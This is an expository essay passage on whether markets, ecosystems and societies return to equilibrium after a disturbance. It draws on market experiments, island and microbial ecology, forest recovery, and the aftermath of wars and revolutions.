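In *Market Design and the Stability of General Equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay (2016) repeated the orbiting version in six sessions of 15 people. Five people each started with 10 units of good A, five with 20 units of good B, and five with 400 units of cash. Each group wanted its own good and one other in fixed proportions. For example, the owners of A wanted two units of B for every unit of A. The only equilibrium prices were 40 for A and 20 for B. Everyone began each four-minute period with their original holdings.

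Prices circled the equilibrium in all six sessions, with no significant tendency to move towards it. Efficiency averaged 77 per cent, only 10 points above the 67 per cent that giving everything to one group would achieve. The owners of A made 51 per cent of the gains and the owners of B 21 per cent.

This is a problem for the idea that trading out of equilibrium explains why prices settle. Within each period, people traded until few useful exchanges remained, much as the theories of Edgeworth and Hahn suggest. But when they got their original holdings back, prices continued around the loop from roughly where they had stopped.

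Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018), in *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, chose tastes and holdings for which the theory predicts that prices will spiral away from equilibrium. They ran six sessions at the California Institute of Technology, each with 9 to 18 people and 9 to 19 trading periods. The equilibrium prices were again 40 and 20. On a graph of the two prices, the theory predicted a clockwise spiral in three sessions and an anticlockwise spiral in the other three. All but one session began with practice trades at a price of 25 for both goods, so prices started fairly close to equilibrium.

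Prices turned in the predicted direction in both versions and moved outwards until they hit a boundary. The software didn't allow prices below 5, and the limited supply of cash kept them from rising indefinitely. The average distance from equilibrium grew from 18 in early trades to 37 in late trades. The distance tended to grow in each of the six sessions, but the trend was statistically significant in only two.

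Each market corrected itself in the ordinary way, with the price of a good responding mostly to excess demand for that good. But these local corrections moved the two prices away from the only point at which both markets would clear.

The traders realized about 75 per cent of the gains available at equilibrium. They usually stopped trading before time ran out, although they could still have made one another better off. Most of the remaining improvements required three people to swap goods at once, and two people trading through an auction can't arrange that. Franklin Fisher had identified the same weakness in the Edgeworth process.

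### Changing the rules of trade

Goeree and Lindsay then ran six more sessions with the same goods, tastes and starting holdings, but had each person fill in a schedule showing how much they would buy at each of a range of prices, instead of making individual offers. A computer added up the schedules and found prices that cleared all the markets, and everyone traded at those prices.

The design draws on a method by the mathematician Stephen Smale. Unlike tâtonnement, it takes account of how each price affects demand for the other goods, and changes all the prices together so that

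dz/dt = −z

where z is the list of excess demands. If one good is short by 10 units and another is in surplus by 4, the shortage falls to 5 in the time it takes the surplus to fall to 2. The sum of the squared excess demands therefore always falls, which gives Scarf's economy a potential function whose lowest point is equilibrium. The method needs to know how demand would change at other prices, and the schedules supply this information.

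The new rules worked well:

| | Double auction | Schedule market |
|---|---|---|
| Price movements | Circled the equilibrium | Stayed near it |
| Efficiency | 77% | 95% |
| Share of gains, owners of A | 51% | 32% |
| Share of gains, owners of B | 21% | 36% |
| Share of gains, owners of cash | 28% | 31% |

Average prices in the schedule market were 40.6 and 22.2, close to the predicted 40 and 20. In the least successful session, good B averaged 28.2. Prices started near equilibrium in the first period because the computer did most of the adjusting before anyone traded. The experiment mainly tested whether people would fill in their schedules sensibly. They had good reason to, because under the software's limits on schedules, nobody could do better than submit an honest one.

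The same people with the same tastes can therefore have a stable target under one set of rules and none under another. The schedule market achieved this improvement with a central computer, which makes it a weaker example of order without a centre. It is close to what Lange imagined in his later essay, except that the computer gets its information about demand from the traders. It doesn't start with target prices, and if people's tastes changed, their new schedules would lead it to different prices. Some real markets use schedules, including electricity markets and the opening of trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

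### Market power and bubbles

Even with a single good, a double auction can fail to reach the competitive equilibrium if some traders have market power, meaning they can profit by holding back units to move the price.

The experiments in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* used markets that divide the gains from trade very unequally at equilibrium. Prices still converged when everyone was told all the values and costs, but giving some traders market power consistently pushed prices away from equilibrium.

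Prices can also go wrong when people buy goods to resell them. In most of the markets above, units lasted only one period. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments with an asset that lasted for many periods and paid a random dividend in each. With 15 dividends left, averaging 24 cents each, the asset's expected value is $3.60, and it falls by 24 cents after each payment. The traders knew the odds and could have calculated this value, but prices often climbed well above it and then crashed. Bubbles tended to shrink or disappear once the same traders had experience with such assets.

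A rising price can attract people who expect it to keep rising. This positive feedback can outweigh the usual negative feedback, even when everyone has enough information to calculate the target.

### From a laboratory to an economy

The controls that make these experiments clear also exclude some of the main conditions that might keep whole economies from converging. The experimenter fixes what each good is worth to each trader, so the results don't test Buchanan's objection that people form their preferences as they trade. Traders also can't invent new goods. Smith pointed out that supply and demand stay constant for several periods in most of his tests, whereas in real markets they may change before prices settle.

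The experiments also give traders new goods or money at the start of each period, every few minutes, so nobody goes bankrupt and early mistakes don't permanently change who is rich. In a real economy, such mistakes can permanently change who is rich, and in Foley's argument this is how early trades affect final prices. The experiments leave out most borrowing and investment too, both of which might make an economy less stable.

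The failures don't carry over directly to whole economies either. Gillen and colleagues chose tastes and holdings that would make prices spiral, and real shoppers are usually more willing than Scarf's traders to substitute one good for another. A session with three goods and 18 people can't show how often an economy with millions of goods meets the conditions for a spiral. To find out, economists would need to measure how real households change their spending when prices and incomes change together.

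## Whether ecosystems return after disturbance

Ecologists can strip a small site of its plants or animals and see what comes back, an experiment nobody could run on a national economy. Unlike Smith with his classroom market, they can rarely calculate the end state beforehand, so they compare the recovering site with its own past or with similar undisturbed sites. Whether the site has returned depends a great deal on what they count, as with the regrown forest described earlier.

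### Animals on mangrove islands

In the 1960s the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson proposed that an island tends towards a fixed number of species. As the island fills up, new species arrive less often, because more of the mainland's species are already there. Species also die out more often, because there are more of them that could die out. The number stops changing when the two rates are equal.

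Suppose the mainland has 100 species. Each day, every species missing from the island has a 1 per cent chance of arriving, and every species on it has a 3 per cent chance of dying out. With 10 species on the island, an average of 0.9 arrive and 0.3 die out per day, so the number rises. With 40 species, 0.6 arrive and 1.2 die out, so it falls. With 25 species, 0.75 arrive and 0.75 die out, so the number holds steady while which species are present keeps changing.

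Simberloff and Wilson (1969), in *Experimental Zoogeography of Islands*, tested the theory on six tiny islands in Florida Bay, each just one or a few mangrove trees in shallow water. They killed the insects, spiders and other arthropods with methyl bromide gas, then counted the species that returned over the next year. Within 250 days, every island except the most distant had about as many species as similar untreated islands. Two untreated islands went from 30 species to 28 (leaving out nine that lived only in birds' nests) and from 20 to 23 during the experiment, but many of the species on them were different by the end.

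Turnover was fast. Simberloff and Wilson estimated a rate of at least 0.67 species per day, though many species must have come and gone between counts. Wilson later told the Academy of Achievement that they never managed to work out the exact rate.

Ants colonized the islands much more predictably than bark lice, tiny insects that graze on algae and lichen. *Crematogaster ashmeadi* was the first ant to settle on almost every island, and the ants that followed were mostly species that live on small islands closer to shore. Simberloff and Wilson recorded 24 species of bark lice, usually no more than four on an island at once, and the islands had few of them in common. Many of these species lasted less than a month. Whether the community seemed to return therefore depended on which group one studied.

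Simberloff and Wilson (1970), in *Experimental Zoogeography of Islands. A Two‐Year Record of Colonization*, counted the species on four of the islands again after two years. The number of species had barely changed and turnover was still high, but on three of the islands the mix of species seemed to be slowly returning to the original one. The mix of species may therefore have a target too, though the tendency to return to it is much weaker.

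On one island, the gas killed about 85 per cent of the tree, and the number of species rose to 135 per cent of the original figure and was still rising after a year. Dead bark shelters many species, whereas the leaves rarely support more than four. The fumigation had changed the island's conditions as well as its state, so the theory doesn't predict a return to the old number. The extra species were mostly ones that live in bark, which supports this explanation, though it could otherwise easily be an excuse for a failed prediction.

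The islands also differ from the markets and societies described earlier, where people respond to a shortage or a neighbour's disapproval. On an island, the number of species can return to its old level even if the animals ignore one another. Simberloff and Wilson give the expected number of species at time t as

S(t) = Σ [i / (i + e)] × (1 − e^(−(i + e)t))

where the sum runs over all the mainland species, i is the rate at which a given species arrives and e, outside the exponential, is the rate at which it dies out. (The e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant.) In the example above, each species is present a quarter of the time in the long run, and a quarter of 100 is 25.

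Hayek rejected the law of large numbers as an explanation for an economy's steady output, but it seems to explain much of the recovery on these islands. Simberloff and Wilson thought interactions between species mattered only later, when predators and competitors had grown numerous enough to eliminate a few species and lower the species count slightly to a lasting level.

### Different species of the same kind

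In *Species divergence and trait convergence in experimental plant community assembly* (2005), Tadashi Fukami and colleagues reported a similar split among grassland plants. They started plots on abandoned farmland with different sets of plants, then let other species colonize them naturally. After nine years the plots still had different species, but their plants had become much more alike in traits such as height or seed size. Neither slow seed dispersal nor pure chance among equivalent species could by itself explain why the traits converged while the species did not. The team concluded that community assembly is "both deterministic and historically contingent", the first for traits and the second for species.

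This experiment varied the starting point instead of disturbing a mature community, so it tests how wide the basin of attraction is. At the species level, the basin didn't include all the starting points.

In 2018 Joshua Goldford and colleagues reported a similar pattern in bacteria. They took 12 samples of soil and leaves and grew the bacteria from each in a liquid whose only food was glucose. Every two days they moved less than a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, and after 12 transfers nearly all the communities had become stable. The samples started with between 110 and 1,290 kinds of bacteria, as distinguished by their DNA, and ended with between 4 and 17. The survivors varied from sample to sample, but most belonged to the same two families, in similar proportions.

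The team then started eight copies of the community from each sample. In 9 of the 12 cases, the copies settled on different species despite having the same origin and food, though their families still matched. When the team replaced glucose with citrate or leucine, the communities converged to different proportions of families, so in Flint's terms, changing the food retargets the system. A computer program could identify the food from the families present with 97 per cent accuracy.

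Species in the same family probably compete for glucose in much the same way, so one can take another's place. No single species took over, apparently because bacteria release waste that others can eat. In one community that the team examined closely, each of the four main types could live on any other's waste.

Some bacterial communities converge even at the level of species. Friedman, Higgins and Gore, in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, mixed up to eight species of soil bacteria in different proportions. Nearly every combination reached a single stable community whatever the starting proportions. They could also predict most of the survivors in larger groups from which species survived in smaller ones, so most of the target community could be specified before the larger group was mixed.

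In *Determinism of microbial community assembly by drastic environmental change*, river bacteria grown on glucose formed one of three communities, dominated by *Pseudomonas*, by *Aeromonas* and *Acinetobacter*, or by *Klebsiella* and *Acinetobacter*. In the strongest glucose solution, all five cultures from upstream took the first form. Of the five from downstream, two took the second form, two took the third and none took the first. These bacteria belong to four different families, so the difference remains even when they are grouped by family. The outcome therefore depended on the source of the water as well as the food.

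The timing of measurements can matter as much as the level of description. Prabhakara, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources*, grew bacteria from garden compost for four two-week rounds and sampled them daily. On glucose, the bacteria that dominated early in a round soon died out and others replaced them, although the functions inferred from their DNA were more stable. On cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls, the dominant bacteria stayed dominant. The five replicate cultures on each food became more alike over time.

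Goldford's cultures got fresh glucose every two days, so they probably never reached the later stages that Prabhakara and colleagues saw. The state they converged to under these repeated restarts may differ from the one they would reach if left alone.

### Tropical forests

The largest body of evidence on recovery outside the laboratory comes from abandoned farmland. In *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery*, Poorter, Craven and colleagues (2021) studied forests regrowing on old fields and pastures at 77 sites in Latin America and West Africa. They estimated how quickly 12 forest attributes approach old-growth values. The table shows some of the results.

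| Attribute | Share of old-growth value after 20 years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Soil carbon, nitrogen and density | 98–100% | 1–9 |
| Plant functioning, such as wood density | 82–100% | 3–27 |
| Number of species | 78% | 37 |
| Diversity of common species | 69% | 59 |
| Mass of living plants above ground | 33% | about 120 |
| Similarity of species to old growth | 33% | about 120 |

Poorter and colleagues point out that a soil scientist would call these forests highly resilient, while a conservationist worried about particular species would not. But the soil figures are less impressive than they look, because farming had left the soil at 62 to 90 per cent of its old-growth values, so it had little to recover. The number of species usually started close to zero.

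The team inferred 120 years of change by comparing plots that farmers had abandoned at different times, assuming that the younger plots would come to resemble the older ones. Results from studies that followed the same plots over time mostly match this kind of comparison, but some plots have developed differently.

A bigger problem for Flint's test is that the team's model assumes a return. It fits each attribute with a curve that approaches the old-growth value:

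R(t) = 100 − (100 − R₀)e^(−λt)

Here R₀ is the starting percentage and λ is the speed of recovery. Suppose an attribute starts at zero and reaches 33 per cent after 20 years. Then λ is about 0.02, and the curve passes 90 per cent after about 115 years. If the forest were heading for a different mix of species, the curve would fit badly or suggest a very slow recovery, but it would not show which mix. The figures in the table therefore estimate how long the forest takes to return, assuming it does. They are also sensitive to the method. The group previously estimated about 70 years for biomass, and attributes the increase to additional sites and a different model.

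Most of the sites had been farmed only lightly or moderately, and many had forest near enough to supply seeds. Poorter and colleagues warn that regrowth may stall where there are no seed trees or where invasive grasses or ferns take over. Gleason said much the same about the forests of Michigan.

### More than one end state

If two sites with identical conditions can support different communities indefinitely, climate and soil don't determine a single target. Ecologists call these communities alternative stable states, an idea that Beisner and colleagues trace to the 1960s.

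The clear and cloudy lakes described earlier are the standard example, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues made famous in a 2001 article. Each state helps to maintain itself. In a clear, shallow lake, underwater plants hold the mud in place and shelter tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. If algae cloud the water enough, the plants die in the shade, and wind and fish then stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water cloudy.

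Dutch lakes seem to fit this account. In the 1980s the Netherlands began to reduce the nutrients flowing into them. Phosphorus and algae declined in most of the lakes, but the water in many of them did not become clearer.

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) accept that field observations like these are only hints. A cloudy lake may be recovering slowly, or something else about it may have changed. A lake with both deep and shallow parts may also change gradually as a whole, rather than jump between two states, because plants disappear from the deep water first.

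Experiments give better evidence. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) reviewed 35 of them in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*. They counted a state as stable only if it had lasted for at least the lifespan of its longest-lived species, since a difference might otherwise persist just because the original residents had not died yet. Fourteen experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short.

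| Setting | Alternative states | No alternative states | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

One of the positive field results came from Arctic salt marshes, which can stay bare after heavy grazing by geese even once the geese are gone. Only two of the experiments used whole lakes, the most famous example of alternative states. One was inconclusive and the other showed no alternative states, so in 2005 the lake example still lacked direct experimental support at full scale.

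The difference between laboratory and field results is hard to interpret. Changeable weather may prevent outdoor communities from settling into separate states, or the states may exist but be harder to detect. Laboratory experiments also mostly used small, short-lived organisms, which makes it easier to wait for a complete turnover. None of the marine experiments in the review found alternative states. But ecologists who cleared patches of seaweed on rocky shores in Maine in 1996 and 1997 and followed them until 2005 later concluded that seaweed stands and mussel beds are alternative states there.

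Eleven of the 35 experiments varied the order or rate at which species arrived, much like the test suggested earlier for Gleason's pools. Three found lasting differences, two found none and six were inconclusive. Two of the experiments that found alternative states used only three species, and one with seven species found none, although some theorists had expected more end states when more species are available.

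These experiments are easy to get wrong. If a species is missing from a community, the residents may be keeping it out, or it may have arrived at a bad time and not arrived again. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to keep reintroducing each missing species after the community has settled, which takes a huge amount of work as the number of species grows.

### What the theory allows

Theory gives reasons to expect all of these outcomes. A standard model of competition is

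dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(Kᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ)

Here Nᵢ is the population of species i, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing if it were alone. The coefficient aᵢⱼ measures how strongly each member of species j holds back species i, and a species' effect on itself is 1.

Around 1970 MacArthur showed that this model has a potential function if competition is symmetric, meaning that any two species hold each other back equally. The function is

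Q = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼNᵢNⱼ − Σᵢ KᵢNᵢ

and it changes at the rate

dQ/dt = −Σᵢ Nᵢ(Kᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ)²

Nothing on the right-hand side can be positive, so Q falls until every surviving species has stopped growing or shrinking.

Q can have more than one low point, however. Take two species that would each level off at 90 if alone.

- If each affects the other half as much as it affects itself, both end up at 60, where Q is −5,400. Any start with both species present leads there.
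- If each affects the other twice as much as it affects itself, one species ends up at 90 and the other dies out, which gives a Q of −4,050. They could balance at 30 each, but Q is −2,700 there, and the slightest imbalance sends the community down towards one side or the other.

In the second case, the species that starts with more members wins, so arrival order matters even though the two species are equally good competitors. The potential function guarantees that the community reaches an equilibrium, but which one depends on the community's history.

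Without symmetry, a community may never come to rest at all. In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard analyzed three species that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. With coefficients chosen for illustration, their model is

dA/dt = A(1 − A − 0.5B − 2C)

dB/dt = B(1 − 2A − B − 0.5C)

dC/dt = C(1 − 0.5A − 2B − C)

Species A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. All three could coexist at 2/7 each, but this balance is unstable. Instead, the species take turns dominating, each for about twice as long as the one before it, while its rivals become rarer and rarer. In a real population, one of the rare species would eventually die out, and then one of the remaining two would eliminate the other.

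If we change the 2 in each of the three equations to 1.5, the species behave like Scarf's prices. The total population settles at 1. The product of the three populations then stays constant, and the populations cycle around a loop that depends on where they started.

May had raised a broader doubt in 1972. He considered a large number of species, S, near a balance at which none of their populations would change. After a small disturbance, each would return to that balance at a rate of 1 if the others had no effect on it. But any given species affects any other with probability C, and the effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For large S, the balance is almost certainly stable if

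σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. If σ is 0.2 and C is a quarter, the left-hand side is 0.8 for 64 species and 1.2 for 144. Adding species at random therefore tends to make a community less stable.

Real species don't interact at random, so the result doesn't imply that rainforests are unstable. It also covers only small disturbances near one equilibrium. A community that leaves this equilibrium might lose some species and settle into a different one, or it might keep fluctuating while a broader measure, such as the number of species, hardly changes.

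Mallmin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fluctuating Growth Rates Link Turnover and Unevenness in Species‐Rich Communities* that chaos caused by interactions between species produces nearly the same pattern of fluctuations in any one species as random variation in growth does. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from the fluctuations what is causing them.

### Discovery or fitting after the fact

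An ecologist who measures enough things about a recovering site will probably find something that has returned. Coarse descriptions are especially likely to converge, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose a region has 200 species, half in one family and half in another, and each site gets ten of them at random. Two sites will share an average of 0.5 species, yet about nine times in ten, a site will have between three and seven species from the first family. Someone comparing the sites could report that species diverge while families converge, even though no process is making the sites more alike.

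*A conceptual framework for the phylogenetically constrained assembly of microbial communities* compares eight microbial datasets. When researchers sorted the microbes into broader groups, the environment explained the differences between communities at least as well as it had with narrower groups. This could mean that related microbes have similar needs, but averaging out random differences between species might also have contributed.

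Chance explains Goldford's result less easily, because the families changed with the food. If each culture had ended up with a random selection from its sample, the families would have been much the same on every food. The idea of comparing families may have come from the first 12 communities, but it was then tested on the later cultures. The river bacteria are a reason not to assume that families are the right level everywhere.

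The mangrove islands are a clearer case of discovery. The theory was already about the number of species before anyone fumigated an island, and earlier counts had established the number each island would have to return to. The numbers could have stayed low or kept climbing on every island. But the number of species isn't a reliable target for every kind of community. *Drivers of diversity within and between microbial communities during stochastic assembly* (2025) notes that microbial communities in seemingly similar environments often differ in how many species they have.

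There can be good reasons to choose a coarse level of description. *Functional biology in its natural context* argues that predictable behaviour in biology always appears at a higher level than the finest one available. For example, a population can grow exponentially, but none of its members does. *Searching for Principles of Microbial Ecology Across Levels of Biological Organization* draws a comparison with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules. Pressure also works for gases that physicists had not studied when they chose it as a variable, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose it to fit their results.

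Ecologists could apply this standard to their own variables by naming the attribute, its expected value and a time limit before they clear a site. They might learn within ten years whether soil carbon in a tropical forest recovers as expected, but a fair test of whether the original mix of species returns would take more than a century.

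## Whether societies return after war and revolution

To learn whether societies recover from war or revolution, researchers usually compare the places or families hit hardest with similar ones that largely escaped. This comparison can show whether the first group caught up with the second, but not whether the war or revolution left everyone poorer than they would otherwise have been.

### Bombed cities

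*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War. The raids destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people. The study covers all 303 cities that had more than 30,000 residents in 1925, about 80 per cent of which had almost no damage. Luck partly determined which cities were damaged. For example, the second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because cloud hid the first-choice target, Kokura.

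The test uses each city's share of Japan's population. In simplified form, it is

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × growth during the war + other influences

where ρ is the fraction of the wartime shock that remains at the end. If ρ is 1, the shock is permanent. If ρ is 0, the city has regained everything it lost. Cities also grew or shrank during the war for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings per resident could predict.

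They first estimated that ρ was about zero by 1960. But the Americans might have bombed fast-growing cities more heavily, and such cities would have grown quickly after the war anyway. After allowing for growth before 1940, they estimated that about a quarter of the shock remained in 1960 and none in 1965. Government money for rebuilding contributed little to the recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and this money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

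The obvious explanation is that people went home. In the 144 cities with casualties, an average of only 1 per cent of residents died, and most of the fall in population came from people leaving after their houses burned down. Davis and Weinstein reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their pre-war growth trends, although the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's. This is only a partial answer, since most residents of both cities survived and many could have come back.

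Davis and Weinstein think the main cause is geography, because a harbour or a plain is as useful after a war as before it. They also found that the regions with the most archaeological sites from the Yayoi period, which ended around AD 300, tend to be the most densely populated today. The correlation is 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Geography explains less about the recovery within Hiroshima. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks, found that the destroyed centre was the main hub of economic activity again within five years. The measured features of each location did not explain the centre's recovery. Perhaps shopkeepers reopened there because they expected everyone else to go back.

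In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and found no sign that cities had settled into a new state after the bombing. A city typically regained its share of the country's manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before.

Vietnam suffered heavier bombing than any country before it. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts. American commanders may have picked districts that were already richer or poorer, so they also predicted bombing intensity from each district's distance to the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South. This method works only if being near the border had no other effect on later prosperity, which is debatable because armies also fought on the ground there.

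Miguel and Roland found that by 2002 there was no robust harm to poverty rates, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density in the most heavily bombed districts of Vietnam. They warn that recovery may be this quick only under certain conditions. The study's replication files, *impact bombing vietnam*, include later corrections to the mapped positions of districts and to the variable that marks former South Vietnam. Both corrections matter because the study's design depends on distance to the border, so the corrected estimates are the ones to use.

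Neighbouring Laos seems to have fared worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) connects the American bombing of the country to its slow growth and lasting poverty. Many of the cluster bombs never exploded and are still in the ground, so the disturbance continues for farmers who can't safely plough their fields. Unexploded bombs can't be the whole explanation, since Vietnam has them too.

### Moves that became permanent

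Before the Second World War, Germany's air hub was in Berlin. After the Allies divided the country, it moved to Frankfurt, and it stayed there after reunification in 1990. *History and industry location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) treats this as a shift from one stable state to another, and rejects the explanation that Frankfurt had become a better site for other reasons. Airlines prefer an airport with many connecting flights, and passengers prefer one with many airlines, so whichever city has the hub tends to keep it.

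*Resetting the urban network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2018) studies a much older example, the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. Town life then stopped for a time in Britain but continued in France. When towns grew up again in Britain, they stood on Roman sites less often than medieval towns in France did. The new British sites had better access to navigable water, which helped towns grow between 1200 and 1800. Michaels and Rauch conclude that history kept many French towns in poor locations.

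French towns did not move towards the water as British ones did, which suggests that geography alone does not determine where towns are. They presumably stayed because moving a working town is expensive and no single family gains by leaving first. Britain recovered only in the coarse sense that it had towns again, in different places.

The length of a disturbance may matter more than its violence. The heaviest raids on Japan took place within five months, and refugees could return before other cities had much time to replace the ones they had left. Germany was divided for four decades, long enough for airlines to build their networks around Frankfurt. In Britain the interruption lasted centuries. These are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways, but a population pushed out of one stable arrangement needs time to settle into another.

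### Families that regained their rank

Wars and revolutions also change who is rich. Before the American Civil War, about half the wealth of the South consisted of enslaved people. Emancipation wiped out this wealth, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Families with larger shares lost more of their wealth. In an interview for the American Economic Association, *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan put the extra loss at about 20 per cent for slaveholders overall and 50 to 70 per cent for the largest. But by 1900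 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the comparison families, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely.

The censuses after 1870 did not record total wealth. According to the paper's 2019 version, the figures for sons' wealth are estimates based on each man's occupation and where he lived. A son who became a merchant counts as having a typical merchant's wealth, even if his shop was failing. The study is therefore better evidence that these families regained their social position than that they regained their money.

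The 2019 version considers several ways fathers might have passed on their position, and favours social connections as the explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less than their own. Such connections could provide a loan or a job. In North Carolina, planter and other landed families owned more than 60 per cent of the mills in the growing textile industry. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie studied a sudden gain in wealth instead of a loss, the Georgia land lottery of 1832, and found that winners did not pass their windfall on to the next generation.

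The ranking of white families within the South returned, but by other measures the region did not. Slavery was gone, and the study leaves out the people whom emancipation freed. White Southerners as a group also stayed behind Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the fathers' losses relative to the North remained among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

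China's revolutions were a more deliberate attempt to destroy an elite. The Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted schools and universities for years. In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and four co-authors report that these measures reduced inequality in the short run, but that the grandchildren of the old elite earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have at least 11 per cent more years of schooling. This is a partial return, since the gap between a landlord and a tenant must have been far larger.

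Shiue and Keller (2025) found in *People versus Places* that elite families also kept their status after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time afterwards. Families that experienced more of the destruction put more emphasis on preparing their sons for the civil service examinations. Unlike the places in Japan, the regions here did not recover, although the elite families did, so whether a society recovered from a war can depend on whether recovery is judged by its families or its places.

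### How conventions settle and tip

Societies also have conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, that people follow mainly because others do. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young described how one could arise without anybody choosing it. In his model, people meet in each round and do best if their choices match. Each person looks at a random sample of recent choices and picks whatever would have worked best against it. Once all the choices on record are the same, nobody has a reason to change.

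Young proved that people in such a game always end up with a convention, provided each sample covers a small enough part of the record. Early accidents determine which convention they reach. Random sampling breaks deadlocks in which two people keep switching choices at the same time and failing to coordinate.

He then lets people make occasional mistakes. Suppose two traders earn 3 each if both use gold, 2 each if both use silver, and nothing if they differ. Gold is better for a trader who expects more than 40 per cent of others to use it. If each trader samples nine past choices, four mistaken uses of gold are enough to make someone abandon silver, but it takes six mistaken uses of silver to make someone abandon gold. If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, six mistakes are roughly 10,000 times less likely than four. Over a long enough period, traders will therefore use gold nearly all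 the time, whichever metal they started with.

Under Flint's test, the number of targets depends on the time horizon. Over a lifetime, gold and silver are separate targets, each with its own basin, but over a vastly longer period gold is the only target. The run of mistakes needed to move a society from silver to gold can take extremely long to occur, so Young's result is a poor guide to what a country will do after a particular war.

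In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested a version of this model with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing or how big it was. Every group soon agreed on a name.

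The experimenters then added people who had instructions to use a different name whatever happened. The table shows the results.

| | Committed minority below 25% | Committed minority of 25–31% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 5 | 5 |
| Groups in which most other members switched | 0 | 5 |
| Others using the new name | 6% on average by the end | 72–100% |

In the groups where the minority failed, the few converts eventually went back to the old name, much as Parsons would have expected, although only the penalty for failing to match corrected them. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

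A simplified calculation shows how a quarter of a group can get the rest to adopt a new name. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 partners and copies the name that most of them used, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If a fifth of the group always uses the new name, an ordinary member has about a 1.2 per cent chance of switching to it. Those who switch make the new name slightly more common, but its use among ordinary members levels off below 2 per cent.

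If the committed share is a quarter, the chance starts at 3.4 per cent. The first switchers raise it to 5.4 per cent and the next to 6.8 per cent. Growth slows near 10 per cent but doesn't stop, then speeds up until everyone has switched. The threshold in this calculation is just over 24 per cent, close to the 24.3 per cent that Centola and colleagues found in their simulations of large populations.

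They stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. It depends on how much people remember, and it could be higher for a custom that people care about than for the name of a stranger's face, which has no emotional or religious meaning. Among the ten groups, the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so there is no evidence for sizes in between.

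Unlike a bombing raid, the committed minority stays, and its members never change their minds, so they alter the conditions under which everybody else chooses. In the model, the others would keep the new name even if the minority left after the switch, because most of their partners would by then be using it. A small group that holds out for long enough could therefore change a society more permanently than a brief disaster that affects everyone.

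### Fines on an alpine pasture

People mostly follow conventions without being forced to, because anyone who departs from one is immediately worse off. A rule against overgrazing is harder to maintain, since each farmer gains by adding a cow while the whole village shares the damage. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes how villagers dealt with this problem.

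One of Ostrom's cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Under rules written down in 1517, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, so each farmer's own hay limited how many they could send. Checking took little extra work, because the villagers had to count the cows anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. An official could fine anyone who sent too many, and kept half the fine.

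This is negative feedback, carried out by a paid official. An extra cow gives the official a reason to impose a fine, the fine makes the extra cow unprofitable, and the number of cows returns to what the rule allows. This works only while the official is honest and the other villagers support the fines. The arrangement lasted a long time, which suggests that it worked, though the rule might also have survived because few people wanted to break it. The best evidence would be a record of herd sizes before and after particular fines.

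### What carried the old order through the shock

A society, unlike a forest, can record what it used to look like. Survivors of a war can use deeds, maps, court judgments and memories to restore what was there before. A society that recovers this way may still pass Flint's test, as the building crew does with its blueprint. But its recovery is not evidence that a collective can return to an earlier state when no part of it has a record of that state.

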